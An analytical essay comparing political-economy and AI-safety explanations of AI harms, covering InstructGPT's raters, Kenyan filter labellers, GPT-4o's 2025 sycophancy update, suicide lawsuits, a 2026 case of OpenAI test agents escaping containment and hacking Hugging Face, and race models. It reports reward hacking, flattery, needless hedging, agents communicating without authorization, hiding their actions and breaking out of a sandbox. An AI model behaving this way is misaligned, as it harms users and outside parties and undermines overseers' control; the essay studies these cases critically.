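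OpenAI's researchers were open about whose wishes the model followed. Contractors supplied the preferences, the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and customers supplied most of the prompts. The researchers pointed out that a customer may want a model that maximizes the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and to save money the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

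The contractors' instructions also had an unintended effect on the model. OpenAI had told them to reward modesty about what one can know, and InstructGPT learned to hedge even when there was little doubt. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The team suspected that the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores in general. If so, this is a mild case of what safety researchers call reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what its designers intended.

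InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. This looks like agreeableness, although the team attributed it to a shortage of such questions in the training data.

### The Kenyan workers and the toxicity filter

The best-known investigation of the labour behind ChatGPT is about workers who labelled toxic text, not workers who ranked its answers. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, published in TIME magazine, Perrigo (2023) reported on about three dozen people in Kenya who worked for an outsourcing company, Sama. They read passages of text and labelled those that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a separate program to detect such text, and built it into ChatGPT as a filter. It also used the work to remove toxic material from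 training data. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia.

The Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of their work. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama disputes the figures, saying that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, but Sama put the number at 70.

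Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm in graphic detail. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read, and called the work "torture". The workers said counselling was rare and unhelpful, partly because of pressure to work faster. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

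This fits the political-economy argument well. The filter protected ChatGPT's users from ugly text and made the product easier to sell, but workers far away had to read that text first, and the contract left their care to another company. The low pay is harder to explain by OpenAI's need to save money. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Adding $5 an hour would have cost OpenAI $80,000, and when Perrigo's article appeared, the company was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. Crawford's other suggestion, that companies have reasons not to look closely at such work, seems a better explanation.

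A safety researcher might have a different worry about the same records. One worker had to label a story in which it was unclear whether a character consented to sex. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence, and the document contains no reply. This lack of support matters to someone who studies labour because a badly paid worker had to make a hard decision alone. It also matters to someone who studies alignment, because her label is of doubtful quality and will affect what the filter lets through.

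Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a separate project, and said it stopped after receiving instructions that referred to illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Workers told Perrigo that their managers had also mentioned his earlier article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to jobs without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. Not all of them wanted such contracts to end. One told Sama that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

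The Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes OpenAI, says a growing body of research shows how precarious this work is. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a data worker called Paul, who knew his project had a large budget but complained that none of it was "trickling down to us". His complaint is about how companies divide the money, which a better reward formula would not change.

### The flattering update of April 2025

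OpenAI still fine-tuned each ChatGPT model on written examples and then rewarded it for good answers, but by 2025 the reward combined judgements of whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe with evidence of whether users liked it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

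OpenAI traced the sycophancy to changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also thinks that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

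Users who press the button have a personal stake in the answer that the contractors lack, and this probably matters. A man who describes a quarrel with his sister gains something from an answer that takes his side, while a contractor ranking that answer gains nothing. A reward built on users' own reactions may therefore give flattery a bigger lead than the 0.41 in the example above, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

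The company's checks also failed. The new version did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but did not require a test for it before release. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

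People were also using ChatGPT for things the early training had hardly covered. Chat made up 8.4 percent of the prompts in the data that trained InstructGPT's reward model, while almost half were requests to generate text. By May 2025, OpenAI reported that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery can do a great deal of harm in advice about whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, far more than in a product description.

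Research with human participants suggests that the harm from flattery can outlast the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports several studies by Stanford researchers, including one in which people held their own conversations with AI models. It concludes that flattery from AI makes people less inclined to help or get on with others, and more dependent on the AI. If so, a company that counts return visits could mistake this harm for success.

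### The self-harm lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. According to Fortune (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length before his safety. Their lawyer said the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win a race.

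OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. OpenAI had given the court transcripts of his chats under seal, and in December 2025 it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them secret.

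Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update it later withdrew, so that version cannot have played any part in his death. The suit concerns how GPT-4o behaved before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. The company's admission about the April update is therefore not an admission about his death. OpenAI restored the earlier version as the more balanced one, but that does not show it was safe for a suicidal teenager.

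Many similar suits have followed. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The judge found too little overlap with the state cases to justify a halt, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling doesn't settle whether the chatbot was to blame.

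Other companies have faced similar lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement ended a case in which a court might have ruled on how far a chatbot's makers are responsible for a death.

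State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that the company uses sycophancy and imitation of human feeling to manipulate people, raising engagement and making them dependent. Texas has sued too, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

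New private suits were filed the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, filed one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family says ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them psychosis. In all three cases, the lawyers allege that OpenAI chose profit over safety.

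A court could find for many of these plaintiffs without deciding why ChatGPT behaved as it did. Under strict product liability, which the Raines invoke, a maker can be liable for a defective design even if it took care and meant well. A deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised and whether it was true. Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, may produce better evidence about motive. Records of how OpenAI weighed session length against warnings would be more informative than either side's public statements.

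### Engagement or a flawed measure

The states and the Raines argue that OpenAI builds and releases flattering models because it needs people to keep using ChatGPT, and flattery holds their attention. If they are right, a non-profit laboratory that earned nothing from people's time should produce a less flattering model, or at least correct a flattering one sooner. ChatGPT's flattery should also gradually disappear if OpenAI found a source of income that did not depend on use.

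The optimization explanation for flattery doesn't depend on a profit motive. Training rewards responses people approve of, people approve of flattery slightly too often, and training amplifies that bias. A university or government department that trained a chatbot on the same ratings should get the same flattery. A new revenue model wouldn't change this unless someone also changed the ratings or their weight in training.

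The events of April 2025 came close to an experiment on this question. OpenAI changed the model's training while its owners, investors and need for revenue stayed the same, and the model immediately became more sycophantic. The company then restored the old version without changing its business. This is good evidence that the reward was the immediate cause, but it is imperfect because OpenAI had made several changes together and could say only that each might have contributed. The account is also OpenAI's own, and as a defendant the company has reason to prefer a technical mistake to a commercial strategy as the explanation.

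InstructGPT's hedging supports the same explanation. Its contractors had no stake in how long anyone used the product, but the model still seems to have exaggerated a trait that OpenAI had asked them to reward. A non-profit whose raters liked flattery would probably get a flattering model too. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on identical ratings at organizations with different sources of income, then compare how much each copy flatters users and how long each organization tolerates it.

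The reward can't explain why OpenAI added users' approval to it, or why the company launched the update despite its testers' doubts. The business explanation accounts better for both decisions. In trials with users, OpenAI measures "usage patterns" as well as ratings. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it gave more weight to ordinary users' enthusiasm than to the unease of testers whose job was to notice such problems. A charity might have made the same mistake, because anybody who wants to help users can be tempted to treat their apparent happiness as a sign of success, but it would have had less reason to hurry.

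The quick withdrawal counts against the simplest version of the business explanation, because OpenAI could have kept a model that its trial users liked if it had wanted only engagement. A critic can reply that the withdrawal was good business too, since a model notorious for flattery would eventually have driven people away. That may be true, but if the profit motive explains both the launch and the withdrawal, it is little help in predicting what the company will do next. The internal records that the plaintiffs hope to obtain could make the explanation more exact, for instance by showing that managers knew about a harmful pattern and kept it because people stayed longer.

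A chatbot funded by advertising has an obvious motive to prolong conversations, because advertisers pay for attention. A subscription removes some of that motive, since the company pays for the computing power that each extra message uses, but a customer who feels admired may be more likely to renew. Only income that doesn't depend on users, such as a public grant, would remove the commercial motive, but the raters' weakness for flattery would remain.

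The flawed measure better explains how the model came to flatter people after the April update, and competition for users plausibly explains why OpenAI trusted that measure. The allegations about longer-lasting dependence instead concern what OpenAI knew and tolerated over months. The business explanation could matter more there, but so far it rests mostly on complaints that OpenAI contests.

The episode also offers only limited support for safety researchers' concerns. The training process and the people who ran it optimized for approval, but the resulting chatbot could flatter people without having approval as a goal. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o planned to win anyone's favour or would have resisted the rollback. The case supports the claim that optimization exploits a faulty measure, but not the further claim that capable systems will seek power. Still, anyone who fears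 that a stronger model will deceive its makers has some reason to worry about a training method that rewards it for pleasing them.

### Which remedy comes first

If engagement is the root of the problem, the natural first step is to make it less profitable through damages for families, penalties for false claims of safety, limits on children's use, or a rule against judging models by how long people talk to them. An ethics scholar would want someone outside OpenAI to enforce these measures, since the company has a stake in the result.

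If the measure is at fault, developers should correct it first. They can give users' ratings less weight, check whether raters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, and test for sycophancy before a release. In 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, refine its training to steer models away from flattery, and treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good.

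The order matters because each remedy can fail without the other. OpenAI's promise to stop a popular launch is most important when a rival is gaining users, which is also when the company will be most tempted to break it. Competition favours whatever keeps people talking. But a court can punish a company for a flattering chatbot without showing it how to build a frank one. A developer afraid of being sued might tell its raters to reward caution, and end up with a model that won't give a definite answer to a question about a cannonball and a pumpkin, or that gives a lonely teenager only a phone number.

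Better conditions for raters would solve part of the measurement problem. If OpenAI paid several people to judge each comparison, it would learn where they disagree, and it could give more weight to the people an answer affects most. Ouyang and colleagues suggested both in 2022. But if 60 percent of well-paid raters still prefer flattery, the reward model will only learn that preference more accurately.

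Neither a better training reward for ChatGPT nor damages for bereaved families would have raised the Nairobi workers' wages or paid for their counselling. Facebook's content moderators in Africa, who are in the same trade, have tried another approach. Columbia Journalism Review notes that after Perrigo reported on their conditions, a lawsuit against Facebook followed in Kenya and the moderators voted to form a union.

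## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, 2026: a fault of the company or of the system

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when hundreds of its agents left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

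Booth reports that some observers saw the incident as the first real case of loss of control, which safety researchers had worried about for years. Others saw a company that had ignored its own alarms. By November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. Investigators will ask OpenAI for different documents depending on whether they want to know why the agents acted as they did or why nobody stopped them.

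### The case against the company

Timnit Gebru asked in WIRED that September whether a bridge can decide to collapse. She thinks people should ask the same questions about OpenAI that they ask after a bridge collapses, including who built it, under what permits, and who is liable. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her broader complaint that AI executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

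*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reading, a timeline drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet in ways the rules forbade, but shut nothing down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test could continue. A second alarm on 5 July revealed a more serious breach inside OpenAI's research systems. The company applied partial fixes and resumed the work on 7 July. On 10 July the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

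Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found one still running on 29 July. OpenAI had also deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work. It has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026).

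Nguyen and her co-authors call such events "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards that a company can answer for. They see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. They think the agents' outputs simply result from human processes and decisions, and that an investigation that begins with the agents' behaviour may end up helping OpenAI defend itself.

A critic of the company can accept that the agents acted independently. Margaret Mitchell went to work at Hugging Face after Google fired her, and in February 2025 she and three colleagues there published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give them, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs its own code. They conclude that the risk to people grows as users give up control. On this argument, the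 agents' independence matters a great deal, and the fault lies in the decision to grant it.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in 2023 that AI developers confuse safety with alignment. A system can meet its makers' specification and still hurt people, so engineers have to assess it together with the environment it runs in. By that standard, a model that attacks software on request may be acceptable in a sealed test environment but not in one it can escape.

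### The case against the system

Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents did it to find out how the test was grading them. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that OpenAI's August report called the episode a "warning shot" and listed reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organizations that investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

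This incident fits the optimizer argument more closely than ChatGPT's flattery did, since flattery needed no plan. The test agents took many steps over several days, and access to another company's systems was useful to them only if it helped their test score. They had therefore acquired an instrumental goal that nobody gave them. Slabe says they also tried to hide what they had done, which fits the argument because discovery could have ended the attempt.

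According to the theory of instrumental convergence, a capable system has a reason to protect its final goal from change, but the agents did nearly the opposite when they adopted each other's goals. Perhaps the adopted goals were only steps towards the same score, which would be consistent with the theory, but present agents may instead have no fixed final goal to protect. There is also no evidence that they were pursuing any goal beyond the test.

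Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denies that the agent went rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that it had cheated. He meant to correct the headlines, but his account is close to what safety researchers fear, which doesn't require the agent to rebel. If training rewards a high score and breaking in raises the score, a more careful company that trains agents the same way will get agents with the same tendency.

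Much of the public argument was about wording. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called it dangerously misleading, though he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must greatly improve their testing and containment. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with Seth. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and hides more important issues. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks such metaphors misdirect public concern and the law.

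They are right about the civilizations. But the safety argument would lose very little if its defenders stopped using all these words. "The agents wanted a better score" can be rewritten as "training had made actions that raise the score more likely" without changing the prediction about the next test.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and denies that the agents were hacking at all. He says OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly, and that journalists repeated a story that suited the industry. His criticism of OpenAI is fair, but his criticism of the journalists overlooks that Hugging Face had announced an unusually automated cyberattack before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to advertise a rival's models.

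### Testing the two explanations

If OpenAI had stopped the work in May, June or early July, its agents would not have reached Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the intrusion. Better management would therefore have been enough to prevent this harm. But the same carelessness would have gone unnoticed outside OpenAI if the agents had had no tendency to look for a way out. The attack required both the carelessness and the tendency, so neither side can win the argument by showing that its own factor was necessary.

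The two factors have different implications for the next test. If a company has a 99 percent chance of containing its agents in each test, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 100 tests. That chance rises if more capable agents are better at finding gaps. The company has to succeed every time for as long as the tendency remains. An ethics scholar can answer that builders and airlines already face permanent hazards that they must control every time, under permits and inspections, and that OpenAI, which had three warnings, could have managed the risk much more carefully.

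Gebru's analogy can also support part of the safety argument. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour in November 1940, four months after it opened. People, not the bridge, were responsible for the collapse. Yet its designers had followed the accepted practice of their day, and stricter enforcement of that practice would not have saved it. Engineers had to learn how wind acts on a long, flexible deck, and then began testing designs in wind tunnels. If agents have tendencies that nobody yet knows how to train away, somebody has to do the equivalent research, regardless of who is liable for the harm.

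Blaming the system does not excuse the company. In English and American law, a person who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was, because tigers are dangerous by nature. By the same logic, evidence that agents tend to break out would strengthen the case against a company that runs them. Nguyen and colleagues still have reason to worry, though. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing US law covers such agents at all.

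Evidence from other companies counts against the view that OpenAI's managers were unusually bad. After the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions that it had missed, from environments that it had left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". Meta disclosed something similar, and Slabe lists both cases. These companies train their models in similar ways and also compete for the same customers, so it is hard to tell whether the training or the competition explains the failures.

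An incident at a tester with nothing to sell would be better evidence of whether the fault lies with the company or the system. Kapoor and Narayanan link to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. The institute has no shareholders, so its own need for revenue can't explain such behaviour, although the company that trained the model may have rushed.

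The two readings also rest on investigations of different things. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, METR and Redwood Research did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated itself. Safety researchers examined the agents and critics of the company examined its management, so it isn't surprising that each group found fault with what it had examined.

### A race in which caution loses

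Neither reading explains why OpenAI restarted the work two days after a serious alarm. Competition is one possible explanation. After the incident, researchers said in Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that the leading companies were racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had modeled such a race mathematically.

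In their model, n teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its system is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

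Suppose first that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. Each then does best, given what the others do, by choosing

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. Safety benefits a team only if it wins, which happens less often when it has more rivals, while the advantage from cutting a corner stays the same size.

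Now let every team know all the capabilities. The leader can afford precautions only up to

s = (its lead over the second team) / e

because if it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to skimp and overtake. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the average lead is one third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The effect can be larger when the teams dislike each other less. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know nothing take full precautions, while two that know everything run a 42 percent risk on average. A team that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much caution it can't afford.

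The model combines the two explanations. A dangerous system causes the disaster, as safety researchers expect, but the level of danger depends on how many companies compete and how much they stand to lose, which is a matter of political economy. The model also suggests that a sensible, risk-averse manager might still restart a test too early. However, the record shows what OpenAI decided in July and when, but doesn't show that it did so because of its rivals.

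The finding about knowledge complicates the case for making AI companies more open. But in the model, the harm comes from knowing rivals' capabilities, so the finding gives no reason to keep accidents secret. Outsiders learn about s when companies publish their accidents.

The model presents companies more favorably than Crawford would. It assumes that a disaster hurts the winner as much as everyone else. In July the damage fell first on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A company that can leave part of the harm to others has even less reason to be careful than the formulas imply. But the model ends when one company wins the race, whereas real companies go on selling products after an accident and can lose customers or end up in court. That gives them a reason for caution that Armstrong and his co-authors left out.

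### Companies as optimizers

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang connects the two dangers more closely. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that improves itself and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already pursue a single goal with the same focus and disregard for consequences, growing as fast as they can and destroying their competitors. In his view, executives who try to imagine a superintelligence come up with unrestrained capitalism because they can't imagine anything else.

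The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2018 with *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that explaining why executives fear something is not evidence about whether it will happen. He also found the explanation poor, since many of the people who developed the fear were academics with no company to project onto a machine.

Alexander is right about the psychology, but his reply doesn't rule out another use of Chiang's comparison. If a company, like an AI, optimizes for a measure that omits much of what people care about, then the agents in July were one optimizer inside another. They pursued a test score for a company that pursued growth, and both gave too little weight to Hugging Face's security. Crawford's mine owners fit the same description.

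Still, unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine, companies consist of people, who need sleep and can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. A company can't copy its best employee a thousand times, and courts can fine it or break it up. These limits are the main reason runaway companies have so far been a political problem and have not ended human control. The limits weaken as companies hand more work to AI.

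### Harm without a single culprit

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, imagined how that might go in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, companies automate their management because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast and in ways too complicated for people to follow. People grow richer for a time, but the companies eventually use up resources people need to live, such as drinking water and farmland, and nobody can identify the decision that caused it.

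Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues even with different participants. If a cautious company refuses to automate, a less cautious one takes its place. He concludes that researchers who study one AI system at a time, and whether it obeys its owner, will miss the danger. In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano objected that the story seems to require an alignment failure somewhere, because owners whose AI systems really served them would not let the companies ruin them.

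A rough test for what happened in July is whether it would also have happened with another company in OpenAI's place. Something similar did happen at Anthropic and Meta, as Critch would expect. But there were also plenty of people to blame. Nguyen and her co-authors can name the day OpenAI's staff saw each warning, and they would probably regard blaming a process without agents as another way to excuse a company. The better conclusion is that a pattern can recur across an industry even though someone could have prevented each instance.

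*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends Critch's concern to society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so those people have some influence even where they have no vote. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to listen to their citizens less because they don't depend on their taxes. If AI replaces most human labour and thinking, other states and companies could need people as little as oil states do.

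Kulveit and his co-authors also argue that these losses would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the law, and AI that produces most of a society's culture could change what people think is normal. This could become irreversible even if no AI system deceives its makers or seizes power.

The Hugging Face incident is not evidence for this argument, because a company could still switch the agents off, and the victim, the police and the Senate could all respond. But the argument should interest ethics scholars, because it concerns dependence and bargaining power much more than clever machines. The remaining disagreement is over who loses. In Crawford's account, the owners of AI companies gain at everyone else's expense, while Kulveit and his co-authors think the owners may eventually lose control too. Anyone who believes that will see less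 point in transferring the systems to better owners and more in keeping human work necessary.

### "Normal technology" after the incident

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a third position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI may transform society as electricity did, but reject the idea that it is a separate species or a superintelligent being. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

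Their confidence rested largely on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and hospitals or banks will be slow to let AI make important decisions. A system has to work reliably on smaller tasks before anyone gives it power, so one that took an order for paperclips too literally would fail long before it controlled a steel industry. The essay also lists many forms of control besides alignment, including monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs.

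Slow adoption by customers does not restrain a system that reaches outsiders while it is still being tested. In July, OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face, which had not adopted them or given them any responsibility. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, an expert said that what happens inside the leading AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside them.

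Kapoor and Narayanan concede most of this. In September 2026 they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now say that AI control (security methods designed for AI agents) is not a solved problem, and that preventing future incidents will take more than applying 30-year-old security practice. This differs considerably from saying that control needs no breakthroughs, though they could reply that steady investment is not a breakthrough.

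They agree partly with each side about blame. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see the incident mainly as a security failure. They share the safety researchers' urgency, but they would rather spend additional money on control than on alignment, and they reject the assumption that an agent outside its makers' control is catastrophic in itself. They recommend identifying particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and building defences against each.

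Kapoor and Narayanan claim one success for their framework, the prediction that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually. They argue that it did, because the agents' conduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is a fair reading of the known cases, but those cases are a biased sample, because agents that hide badly are more likely to be discovered. Anthropic overlooked three intrusions until the news about OpenAI made it check. It found them once it looked, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but nobody knows how many intrusions other companies have yet to find.

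Some critics of the industry object to the word "normal" for another reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, Watters (2026) examines the label as rhetoric and rejects it. An ethics scholar has an obvious reason to reject it, since a technology can be normal and still be objectionable, like the mining that Crawford condemns.

Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in it and governments push them to. Safety researchers object to this optimism. Many expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make monitoring less useful just as it became more necessary. Future incidents can help settle the disagreement. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, companies should catch their agents earlier as the agents improve, and fewer victims should have to discover the attacks themselves.

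## The calls to slow AI in 2023 and 2026: distant dangers and present harms

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The non-profit, which works on existential risk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, Häggström, Critch, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

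The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause, which governments would impose if the companies did not agree to it. They did not ask for a halt to all AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the request concerned a very small group of developers and did not affect products already on the market. During the six-month pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic.

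The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave reasons from both AI ethics and AI safety. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk "loss of control of our civilization". It added that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions.

The letter cites the Stochastic Parrots paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, among other research, to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" endangers society. The Stochastic Parrots paper was an awkward choice of evidence, since Bender and her co-authors had denied that language models understand anything.

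The paper's four listed authors replied at the end of the month. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had made in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and turned the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, argues that harm follows from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

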